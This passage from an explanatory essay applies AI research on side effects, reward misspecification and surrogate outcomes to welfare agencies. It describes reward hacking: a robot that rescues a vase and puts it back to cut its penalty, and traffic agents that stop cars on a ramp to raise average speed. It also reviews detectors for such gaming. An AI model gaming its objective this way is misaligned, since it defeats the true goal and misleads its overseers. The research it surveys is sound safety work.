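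No agency can calculate how well a town could achieve a randomly chosen goal, but its officials can ask what a decision would prevent anyone from doing later. For example, dismissing the last staff who can assess a claim by hand rules out many possible corrections.

### What would have happened otherwise

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, and the obvious choices can lead to strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two conveyor belts. One carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot has a reason to take the sushi away, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats it. On the other belt, a vase is about to fall off the end and break, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline. The robot therefore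 rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

A third baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The comparison must include later effects, or it will miss delayed ones, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the robot places it on the belt. In the benefits-review example, suppose the agency incurs a penalty of 0.4 million for each point of trust it loses by reviewing this year instead of doing no reviews. If the penalty covers only the trust lost by the end of the year, the agency chooses a review intensity of 0.92. If it also covers all later years, the agency chooses 0.2, the best level.

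For a welfare office, "doing nothing" has no clear meaning. It could mean paying every claim without checking it, paying nobody, or carrying on as it did last year. Almost any scheme looks harmless compared with paying nobody, and even ordinary checks look harmful compared with paying every claim. Landlords also accept tenants because they expect the office to pay, and charities plan around the people it turns away, so nobody can assume that everyone else would have acted the same without the office.

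*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes the baseline as what happens by default, which is not necessarily a safe or good course of action, and notes that in many settings it isn't obvious how to set it. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), the measure of change and the strength of the penalty are also hard to choose.

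The more recent *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the comparison person by person. It subtracts a penalty for the harm rate, which is roughly the chance that an action leaves someone worse off than a reference action would have. Suppose a change gives 90 claimants 10 points each and takes 30 points each from another 10. The average gain is 6 points, but with a penalty weight of 100, the 10% harm rate produces a penalty of 10 points, so the system rejects the change. The penalty seems useful for catching harms that don't show up in an average. But it also counts every loss as a harm, even the loss of an unfair advantage. Almost any new timetable for Boston's schools would have made some family worse off, and so would have incurred a penalty.

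### Simulated traffic and a simulated pandemic

Experiments on larger simulations show how a plausible objective can go wrong and whether staying close to a trusted policy (a rule for choosing actions) helps. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed objectives for four simulated settings: traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. Some had the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and some measured too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. They trained software of different sizes on each objective and scored it on the true goal.

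Five of the nine objectives led to worse results on the true goal, and in four of those cases the decline was sudden. In one simulation, cars joined a highway from a ramp. The true goal was short journeys, and the proxy was high average speed. Small models learned to merge with only a slight effect on other traffic. Larger models kept their cars stopped on the ramp, so the people in them never reached their destinations, but the average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down.

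In the pandemic simulation, the software set the level of restrictions, and the proxy covered health and the economy but not political consequences. Larger models imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy, but it imposed strict rules while the public could see little sign of disease, and Pan and colleagues point out that this might cause unrest.

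In most cases the proxy and the true goal were still positively correlated after training, so checking the correlation would have reassured an analyst. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that raised an alarm if new software behaved too differently from a trusted policy. One detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 89% of the time in a traffic simulation and 45% of the time in the pandemic simulation. Guessing would give 50% in both. Every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task.

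Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the trusted policy during training instead. They start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal under ordinary behaviour. Average speed does track journey times when people drive normally, since human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp for ever. If r is the correlation under the trusted policy, they prove that

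true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The proxy gain and the true gain are both measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations. χ² measures how differently the new policy distributes its time among situations and actions compared with the trusted one. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The software therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the trusted policy.

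A penalty for departing from a trusted policy can compare either the actions that the new and trusted policies take in each situation or the situations that they lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues found that comparing situations works better. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one made almost identical individual decisions but produced blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range. Slow harm in a public service can escape notice in the same way. An auditor who compared this year's benefit decisions with last year's might find nothing unusual in any file, even as the claimants' circumstances steadily changed.

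The table gives scores on the true goal, where higher (less negative) is better. The traffic scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Trusted policy, unchanged | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for different actions | −1.29 | −12.20 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for different situations | −1.15 | −10.24 |
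| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 | −2.65 |

The penalty for reaching different situations than the trusted policy would prevented disaster in both simulations. In traffic, it achieved 84% of the possible improvement over the trusted policy. In the pandemic, it achieved only 21%, so staying close to the trusted policy sacrificed most of the possible benefit. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true scores.

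Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that software trained with the method still sometimes entered situations that the trusted policy never reached, where the correlation gives no information about the true goal. Longer training for the part of the software that detects such departures reduced them. Liu and colleagues also trained software against the worst true goal consistent with the correlation, which improved its worst-case results. Somebody still has to estimate the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the figure.

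*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the old, trusted policy to correct the objective. The method shows a judge what the new and old policies did, asks which is better, and lowers the proxy's score for whatever the judge disliked. In the same traffic and pandemic simulations, among others, it beat the old policy every time. It worked well even when the old policy was random, so the old policy doesn't have to be good.

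An agency could copy this by showing claimants and officials complete case histories from a pilot and from ordinary offices. But the judges in the experiments were simulated. They scored outcomes by the true goal, with some random error, and saw each run from beginning to end. People comparing two ways of running benefit reviews would have to wait years to see the results of either.

### Pilots, slow rollouts and expiry dates

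Governments already have rough equivalents of these methods. A pilot, for example, limits how much of the world a new system can change. If the invented benefits agency tries full reviews for one year in a tenth of its offices, the eventual net loss is 0.6 million, compared with 6 million if it tries them everywhere.

The pilot is much worse at revealing that loss. After one year, even an evaluation that valued trust correctly would report a gain of 0.84 million, because most of the loss of cooperation would come later. A pilot may also miss harms that depend on the scale of the program. Newspaper stories about Robodebt's wrong debts appeared only after the full launch, and such stories can reduce trust among people who have never met a reviewer. Officials also have to be willing to act on a pilot's results. Robodebt went ahead even though most people in its pilots had not made contact.

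A slow rollout can provide a better comparison if the order is random. Mexico's PROGRESA randomly selected which of 506 villages would receive its grants first, and the others waited about a year and a half. During that time, researchers could compare villages that received grants with villages that didn't. Afterwards they could compare only villages that had joined about 18 months apart, which makes very late effects hard to detect.

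Proposition 4 requires the service to change slowly compared with the time people take to notice and respond, which can be years for slow harms. In the benefits-review example, just over half of a change's eventual effect on trust appears within seven years. If the agency raised its review intensity by 0.1 at a time and waited to see half the effect of each step, it would take about 70 years to reach full reviews. No ministry will wait that long, so slow rollouts help with slow harms only when combined with a forecast.

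Reversible steps are more practical, but an agency can reverse a decision without reversing its effects. The invented agency can stop all its reviews in a day, but the trust it has lost takes years to return. Where possible, an agency should make its mistakes easy to undo. For example, if it keeps paying a claimant during a review, a mistaken suspicion leads to some paperwork. Stopping the payments could make the claimant lose their home, and they may not get it back even if the agency repays the money later.

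A programme introduced slowly can also become hard to reverse. Britain introduced Universal Credit gradually from 2013. By 2018 the National Audit Office had concluded that it was not yet value for money, and that returning to the old benefits would be complex and expensive. The Department for Work and Pensions could drop its review-selection model fairly easily while the model is only on trial, but will find that harder once it has reorganised staff around the model and the Treasury has counted the savings.

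A programme with an expiry date ends unless somebody decides to renew it. The expiry date also forces the regular revision that Proposition 4 requires. But legislators can treat renewal as a formality. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date at the end of 2005, and then made 14 of them permanent. After five years of full reviews, the invented agency could show ministers savings of 10 million every year, and they would probably renew the programme without a debate. An expiry date is therefore much more useful if the law specifies what evidence the agency must present, including evidence on outcomes outside its target.

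Expiry dates are better suited to government powers over people than to benefits that help them. South Africa's relief grant began in 2020 as a temporary measure, and the government has extended it several times. Before each deadline, millions of people are unsure whether they will have the money next year.

### When current practice is the problem

All these methods protect present conditions to some degree, which is a poor idea if those conditions are unjust. Suppose the four-attribute agency had started with 2 each for savings and speed, and only 1 each for care and trust. Holding care and trust constant would let savings and speed rise to 7 each, while claimants would mistrust the agency indefinitely. In Boston, a penalty for changing school start times would have protected a timetable dating from 1990 under which poorer teenagers tended to start earlier.

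Not acting can also do harm, and impact penalties exclude that harm by design. If a welfare office underpays people by default, the underpayment is part of the baseline and doesn't count as a side effect. The English four-hour target seems to have saved lives, so introducing it cautiously over ten years would probably have led to more deaths.

A pilot can lose as much as it saves. Trying a new claim form in a tenth of offices for three years gives up 13.5 million if using the form in every office would gain 5 million a year, and saves 13.5 million if it would lose 5 million a year. Agencies usually justify pilots by arguing that they can expand a good scheme later but may not be able to repair the damage from a bad one. That is often true of enforcement but much less true of help, because someone who loses a home while waiting for a grant has also suffered irreversible damage. A sensible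 agency would therefore introduce new penalties more slowly than new payments.

Some of the conservatism comes from using one baseline for two purposes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses its baseline to measure how much a system has changed, not to judge how well it performs. A welfare office needs a baseline for each purpose. It can compare a new scheme with last year to see what the scheme changed, and with what claimants are legally owed to judge whether the change was good. An agency could also use its best-run office as the trusted policy instead of the average of current practice, although the proxy may be less reliable there if the claimants are different.

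Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that restricting change at each step doesn't have to preserve the status quo. In Proposition 5, the system may trade off only the most and least sensitive attributes at each stage, while everything else stays fixed. If somebody always identifies the right pair, the service converges on the best possible state. The mistrusted agency that started at 2, 2, 1, 1 would exchange savings for care, then savings for trust, then care for speed, and after these three rounds its total would be almost exactly 20. This method still relies on the same knowledge of what matters most.

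None of this is a reason to end an unlawful practice gradually. When the Australian government finally accepted that averaged income could not prove a debt, the people receiving its letters would have gained nothing if it had first tried stopping the letters for only a small group.

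## Estimating late effects from early data

After one year, a pilot of full reviews at the invented benefits agency looks like a success, because most of the lost cooperation comes later. Officials who can't wait ten years have to forecast that loss from what they can measure now. Medical researchers often do something similar. Finding out how long patients in a cancer trial live could take many years, so researchers may measure whether the tumours shrink instead. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measurement used to predict a late outcome.

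Surrogates can mislead. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval because it reduced plaque in the brain, even though two large trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

### The Prentice condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when researchers can rely on a surrogate. Once they know the early measurement, knowing who received the treatment should tell them nothing more about the late outcome. Researchers now usually write this as

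Y ⫫ W | S, X

Y is the late outcome, W is whether the person received the treatment, S is the early measurements, and X is what researchers knew about the person beforehand. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

Suppose the agency reviews one of two similar claimants, and a year later both score 70 for trust. If the condition holds, they are equally likely to report a new job in year ten. The condition fails if the review also taught the reviewed claimant that contact with the agency brings trouble, and the trust score doesn't reflect this. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from schools, where smaller classes may raise adult earnings partly through skills that standardised tests do not fully capture.

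The condition can fail even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogate. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, point out that people with more free time both watch more on a streaming service and are less likely to cancel. Suppose two subscribers each watch ten hours a week, but one would watch only eight without a new feature. That subscriber probably has less free time and is more likely to cancel. Knowing who had the feature therefore helps to predict who will cancel, even among people who watch the same amount. Because free time affects both viewing and cancellation, past data will also exaggerate how much an extra hour of watching reduces cancellations. A benefits agency could make the same mistake if claimants with settled lives both trust it more and find it easier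 to report changes.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that researchers can check the criteria only if they have the late outcome for both treated and untreated people, and with that data they have little need for a surrogate.

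### Building a surrogate index

A single measurement is unlikely to meet the condition, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index. They need old data with early and late measurements for the same people, and new data from a trial of the programme, which contain only early measurements. The old data needn't show who took part in any programme.

Researchers start by fitting a model to the old data that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements:

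μ(s, x) = the average Y among people with S = s and X = x

They then use μ to calculate a predicted late outcome for everyone in the new trial. Finally, they compare the groups:

estimated effect = average μ in the programme group − average μ in the comparison group

Suppose the benefits agency has old records of claimants' trust after one year (from 0 to 100), whether they answered letters on time that year, and whether they reported changes promptly in year ten. The model that fits best might be

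chance of prompt reporting (%) = 10 + 0.5 × trust + 30 × answered letters

In a new trial, reviewed claimants have an average trust of 76 after a year, and 85% of them answer letters on time. In the comparison group, average trust is 80 and 90% answer on time. The formula predicts prompt reporting in year ten of 73.5% for reviewed claimants and 77% for the others, so the agency would expect the reviews to lower it by 3.5 percentage points. The relative weights of trust and answered letters come from the old data, so nobody had to guess them.

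The estimate is right on average if the trial allocated people at random, the Prentice condition holds, and people with the same early measurements go on to have the same late outcomes in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues call this last condition comparability. An agency that used records from 2016 to make a forecast for 2036 would be assuming that claimants with a given trust score still behave as claimants with that score did in 2016.

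### Nine years of job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a California programme that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial began in the late 1980s, and researchers followed participants' employment for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years.

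Athey and colleagues tested whether they could have found this out sooner by setting aside Riverside's later results. They fitted their model to 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had been in the programme there, and applied it to Riverside's early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares estimates from the index with those from assuming that the average effect so far will continue. All effects are in percentage points.

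| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect. Extrapolating from the same data would have given an estimate nearly twice the actual effect, because the effect was large at first and then faded. Athey and colleagues also report that the index's standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of results. The index can be more precise because its predictions leave out later events, such as an illness, that have nothing to do with the programme.

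This is an impressive result, but the test was fairly easy. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so the index already used a sixth of the data it was meant to predict. Employment in one year also helps predict employment in the next. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough, since using only the first quarter would have given an estimate of 1.1 points.

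Athey and colleagues could also check their assumptions, because the later results existed. Given six quarters of a person's records, knowing whether they had been in the programme barely improved predictions of their employment over the nine years, as the Prentice condition requires. Comparability failed, but employment in Riverside was only about one percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same early records. Without the Prentice condition, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise, so they could not establish by themselves that the programme helped.

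Athey and colleagues suggest a public library of indices of early outcomes that have already matched late results in several studies. A new job-training scheme could then use an index that had worked before, but benefit reviews would need their own.

### A wider test on nine trials

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise with nine randomised trials from development economics. The trials included cash grants in Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan, and followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues calculated the true late effect, then removed the treated group's late outcomes and tried to recover the effect from earlier surveys.

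The true effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated them by about 0.05 on average, or roughly half. Its estimates were more precise than those from the real late data, with standard errors 52% as large, but they were further from the truth.

The most likely reason is that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes worked. For example, deworming may raise adult income by improving both schooling and social skills, and an index that includes only schooling will miss the gain from social skills. Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction models, which predicted a late outcome close to the average for nearly everyone. That explanation is weaker, because predictions from even a perfect index leave out chance variation and so fall closer to the average than the real outcomes.

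Bernard and colleagues found that choosing the model that best predicts individual outcomes made little difference to these errors. A model can predict well from factors that the programme does not change, which do not help in estimating the programme's effect. The index seemed less accurate for complex programmes than for simple ones, with average errors of 0.107 and 0.059, but with only 16 treatments to compare, the difference could have been due to chance. The results may also overstate the method's accuracy, since researchers tend to follow up trials whose early effects they expect to last.

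Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's true effect. That is cautious when the effect is a benefit, but it can understate a harm. One year of full reviews at the invented agency saves 10 million and eventually costs 16 million in lost cooperation. If the index captured only half the loss, the agency would see a cost of 8 million and go ahead with the reviews.

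An index can also overstate the effect of a new programme. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that this happens when early success in the old data attracted further investment, because the index credits the early success with the results of that investment. For example, if an agency had given extra staff to the offices where trust first improved, its records would exaggerate the long-term benefit of an early gain in trust.

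### Programmes that never stop

Most of these trials tested something that ended, such as a grant or a course of treatment. Public systems usually keep running, which creates another problem for an index. In the benefits-review example, one year of full reviews lowers trust by 4 points. If the agency's old records come from claimants who had one bad year and then recovered, a 4-point gap in those records shrinks to about 1.5 points by year ten, so the index will predict a loss of about 1.5 points. If the reviews continue every year, the true loss by year ten is 26 points.

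The Prentice condition fails here because trust after one year contains no information about the next nine years of reviews. The agency could instead estimate the effect of each year's reviews separately, let each effect fade by a tenth a year, and add them up, which gives the correct 26 points. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* develops a more general method, in which the long-term effect depends on both the treatment and early measurements. This method outperformed existing ones in two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

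### The surrogate paradox

Getting the size of a late effect wrong matters less than getting its direction wrong. The direction can be wrong because of the surrogate paradox, in which a programme improves an early sign that normally goes with good late outcomes but makes the late outcome worse. Bibaut and colleagues describe how this could happen if a change greatly increased viewing among subscribers who were unlikely to cancel anyway and slightly reduced it among those close to cancelling.

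The same thing could happen if a benefits agency moved its service online. Suppose half its claimants are confident with forms and half are wary of them. The agency measures satisfaction out of ten after three months, and the late outcome is the share of claimants who still report changes promptly after five years.

| Claimants | Satisfaction, old service | Satisfaction, online | Reporting promptly, old service | Reporting promptly, online |
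|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident half | 8 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| Wary half | 4 | 3.5 | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone | 6 | 6.25 | 70% | 65% |

In the old data, each extra point of satisfaction is associated with a 10 percentage point increase in prompt reporting. Average satisfaction rises by a quarter of a point online, so an index would predict that prompt reporting rises by 2.5 percentage points, but it falls by 5.

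Some Texas schools raised their pass rates by moving weak pupils into special education, and those pupils earned less at 25.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, people with better early scores must have better late outcomes, both with and without the programme. Second, the programme must not reduce the share of people above any given early score. Third, among people with the same early score, those in the programme must do at least as well later as those outside it. The agency could check the second condition within three months by comparing the spread of early scores. Half of claimants score 3.5 online, while everyone scores at least 4 with the old service, which is a warning that the average score does not show. The agency could not check the third condition until the late outcomes arrived.

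These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so if one fails, that doesn't prove a programme is harmful. Statisticians have tried to estimate how likely the paradox is in a new study that measures only the surrogate, as in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025). But according to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026), the existing methods rely on strong assumptions about how the early and late outcomes vary together.

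### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem, because the large ones run thousands of short experiments a year and want users to stay. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

Most participants thought that effects seldom change direction. Netflix reviewed 200 past experiments and found that in 95% of them, a decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants suspected that published research exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers, but they accepted that systematic public evidence is scarce. Two months is also a short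 time for a benefits agency.

The reported reversals came mostly from changes to how a platform judges the quality or relevance of content, and from heavy monetisation in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Some pricing experiments also reversed, with results that depended on how far ahead customers booked.

In tests at Facebook and YouTube, the early effect on usage was the reverse of the later one. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several measures of quality, including one for clickbait, from the formula that ranked the posts they saw. After one month, these users were more active by most measures, and the number of items they saw was up by about 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher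 than in the comparison group.

Quality is probably the area most like a public service, because clickbait gains attention but lowers users' confidence in what they will find. Reversals could therefore be fairly common among the changes that most resemble benefit reviews, even if they are rare across all platform experiments.

Evidence from platforms may also not apply to public agencies because citizens can't leave. A user who tires of a website stops visiting, and the company records the loss within weeks or months. A claimant who needs the money keeps claiming from an agency they distrust, so continued use reveals little about what they think of it. They are more likely to show their distrust by not reporting a change in their circumstances or not answering a letter, possibly years later. If someone gives up on a valid claim, the agency's spending falls, which could look like an improvement.

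Participants also found that elaborate indices often predict a long-term outcome no better than an early measurement of the same outcome, as when first-week visits are used to predict visits after six months. But they mostly judged a method by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term data. In Riverside, the early employment effect had the right sign but was nearly twice the right size. That would be good enough for a company choosing between two page designs, but a ministry weighing lost cooperation against savings also needs an accurate estimate of the size.

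An index that estimates late effects from early data often has narrow margins of error. These margins account for chance, but not for the possibility that the index's assumptions are wrong.

Where possible, the participants preferred to learn from past experiments over ordinary records. Bibaut and colleagues propose a method that compares the effects of many past experiments on both the early measurements and the late outcome. Random allocation removes the influence of hidden differences between people, such as free time. The method needs many experiments with late results, but most platforms have too few, and most ministries are even less likely to have enough. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

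### Using an index as a target

An organisation may be tempted to optimise an index that predicts late outcomes well. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, did so at the *Boston Globe*, which wanted to offer discounts to the digital subscribers whose long-term revenue the discounts would raise most. They predicted each subscriber's later revenue from six months of payments and reading, and chose discounts to maximise the prediction. Once the real revenue figures came in, this policy did about as well as one based on them. Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach was worth $4–5 million over three years. They also kept giving some discounts at random so that they could update the policy if subscribers changed.

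The index is a proxy, so there is a risk of overoptimising it. In one of the workshop's examples, a team finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after sixty, and then sends users a notification every seven days. The early figure rises but no longer predicts the late one. A benefits agency would reduce this risk if it treated the index like its trust survey and rewarded nobody for raising it.

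### Training a classifier to respect a limit on late harm

In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) offer a way to build a limit on late harm into the software from the start. Their method, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), trains a classifier, software that sorts cases into categories such as "review" and "don't review". In their lending simulations, Liu, Dean and colleagues assumed they knew how much each loan would change a borrower's score. ELF instead estimates such effects from records of what happened after past decisions.

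ELF looks for an accurate classifier that also satisfies

Pr(average late outcome ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the lowest acceptable average for a group, and δ is the accepted risk of returning a classifier that breaks the limit. If δ is 10%, the agency can be 90% confident that the limit holds.

For every past case, the agency needs the facts it had at the time, the correct answer, the decision its old system made, the probability that the old system would make that decision, and the late outcome. ELF uses some of these records to choose a promising classifier and the rest to test it. The new classifier would have made different decisions from the old one, so the test gives each past case a weight:

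weight = chance of that decision under the new classifier ÷ chance under the old one

Suppose the old system reviewed half of all claims of a certain type, and the new one would review a quarter. ELF then multiplies the late outcomes of reviewed claimants by 0.5 and those of unreviewed claimants by 1.5. It averages the weighted outcomes, subtracts a margin for chance, and checks whether the result is still above τ. If it isn't, ELF returns "No Solution Found". An agency should welcome that result when the evidence is weak, even though it may conflict with an announced launch date.

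Small harms need a lot of data. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a new classifier would leave average trust 1 point above the limit, ELF needs about 660 records before its margin for chance shrinks to 1 point at 90% confidence. If trust would be only a tenth of a point above the limit, it needs about 66,000. (Both figures ignore the extra noise from the weights.)

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care, training classifiers to predict who would later have a full-time job. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a classifier that broke the limits for Black or white young people, whereas classifiers from existing fairness methods always broke at least one. With 1,000 records, ELF's classifiers were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the others, but the gap narrowed with more data. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a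 classifier 91% of the time.

Weber and colleagues simulated the late outcomes in this test with a formula that combined the classifier's decision with random noise. The test therefore confirms the statistics, but it doesn't show that an agency could measure a real late harm well enough to use them.

ELF's guarantee also holds only if the world has not changed since the agency collected its data, and data on ten-year outcomes are at least ten years old. The old system must also have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. If an agency has always reviewed every claim with a mismatch in its records, it has no evidence about what happens when it leaves such a claimant alone. Finally, ELF assumes that a decision has the same late effect whichever classifier makes it, which would be wrong if claimants resent a review more when all their neighbours are reviewed too.

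### When nobody recorded the late outcome

The surrogate index and ELF both need the late outcome to have been recorded at least once. Yang and colleagues contrast this with older marketing models, which can forecast a customer's lifetime value without observing it, by assuming a formula for how quickly customers leave. The forecasts in the benefits-review example also rely on an assumption, an invented 10% recovery rate.

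California could test its job-training programme because its unemployment insurance database already held years of employment records. Most agencies have no comparable records of whether people consider them legitimate. A benefits office may know who repaid a debt in 2016 and who appealed, but not who thought the office was entitled to decide. National surveys of trust are little help if they interview different people each time, because an index needs early and late answers from the same person. Tyler interviewed the same 804 people in Chicago twice, but only a year apart.

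Claimants' cooperation is easier to estimate, because many agencies could work out from old case files who answered letters and who reported changes late, and build an index for those outcomes now. The index would cover part of the harm from a loss of legitimacy, but would miss the distrust of claimants who cooperate only because they can't afford not to.

Liu and colleagues' method could help an agency that has late outcomes for only some of its claimants. It starts from an estimate that does not assume the Prentice condition, and switches to a surrogate-based one only when the likely gain in precision outweighs the likely error. But it needs some late outcomes. If an agency began interviewing a sample of claimants about trust this year and kept interviewing the same people, it could build its first ten-year index in 2036. Until then, its forecasts of lost trust would depend on assumed numbers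 like the 10% recovery rate.

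## Watching for slow harm after a system is launched

An agency that has no ten-year records can start collecting them on the day it launches a system. The records help only if the monitoring has four things: a measure that changes when people are harmed, a comparison that shows whether the system caused the change, a rule for deciding when the change is big enough to matter, and someone who has the power to act and uses it. If a survey has a 58% chance of detecting a fall in trust, and ministers act on half of such findings, a fall in trust leads to action only 29% of the time. Robodebt failed mainly on the last requirement, since the warnings reached people who could have stopped it.

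### Five signals

| Signal | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trust survey | Gradual change across many claimants | People who have stopped claiming or don't answer surveys |
| Appeals and overturned decisions | Mistakes about people who fight them | Mistakes that people accept, and correct decisions that they resent |
| Complaints | Delay, rudeness and distress, soon after they happen | People who think complaining is pointless |
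| People who stop claiming | Claimants who give up | Claimants who distrust the agency but need the money |
| Staff reports | Strange cases and bad rules, often very early | Changes too small to show in any one file |

The share of appeals that succeed is easy to misread. In Britain, claimants have for years won well over half of the tribunal hearings about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. That is a poor record, but it doesn't mean most decisions are wrong, because most claimants never reach a hearing. The department can also lower the share by conceding strong cases before they are heard, which helps only those claimants.

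Complaints can even fall as treatment gets worse. Suppose an agency treats 10,000 people badly in a year, and a tenth of them complain because they expect someone to listen. A few years later it treats 15,000 people badly, but only one in twenty still expects that and complains, so complaints fall from 1,000 to 750.

A count of people who stop claiming a benefit includes both those who found a job and those who gave up, so an agency has to find out what happened to them. In 2018, Arkansas began requiring some people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to report their working hours, and about 18,000 lost their cover within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) surveyed the people the rule was aimed at and found that employment had not risen, and that more than 95% already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

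Staff often see trouble first, as at the Bristol Eye Hospital, where their incident forms eventually revealed the patients who had lost their sight. But staff can only report what they see, and a caseworker who handles a different claimant every half hour won't notice that people in general have become slightly less forthcoming. Of the five signals, only the survey measures that kind of change directly.

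### What a survey can detect

In the benefits-review example, full reviews lower trust from 80% to 76% in the first year. Suppose the agency surveys 1,000 claimants just before the launch and another 1,000 a year later. Such surveys differ by chance, so at the usual 5% significance level the agency would treat a difference as real only if it were at least about 3.6 points. The true drop of 4 points is just above that, so the agency would detect it about 58% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the agency would need about 1,700 people in each survey.

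The choice of baseline matters more than survey size. The table gives the chance of detecting the drop with 1,000 people a year.

| Years of full reviews | True trust (%) | Compared with the year before | Compared with the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 72.4 | 45% | 98% |
| 3 | 69.2 | 36% | over 99% |
| 5 | 63.6 | 23% | over 99% |
| 10 | 53.9 | 11% | over 99% |

Trust falls by less each year as it approaches 40%, so an official who compares each survey with the previous one becomes less likely to detect a drop as the years pass. If the official instead compares each survey with one taken at launch, there is almost no doubt by the second year that trust has dropped. If an agency holds its first survey a year late, its later comparisons will always miss 4 points of the drop.

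If the agency instead raises its review intensity by 0.1 a year, the first year's drop is only 0.4 points, and the survey has about a 6% chance of detecting it, hardly more than the chance of a false alarm. Even when each year's result is compared with the level at launch, the chance of detecting a drop reaches only about 50% in year four and 80% in year five.

Interviewing the same people twice is much more precise because lasting differences between people cancel out. If 70 of 1,000 claimants lose their trust over the year and 30 gain it, the agency has a 98% chance of detecting the 4-point drop. But people who have lost trust may be the most likely to refuse a second interview.

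The national surveys of trust that governments already pay for are nearly useless for this purpose. If claimants make up 5% of the public and no one else's trust changes, a 4-point drop among claimants lowers the national figure by 0.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, a government would need about 630,000 people in each survey, assuming that trust among the public also starts at 80%.

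### Comparison groups

A drop since launch might come from a recession or a scandal elsewhere rather than the system. The most convincing way to find out is to choose some offices at random, leave them without the system for several years, and compare them with the rest.

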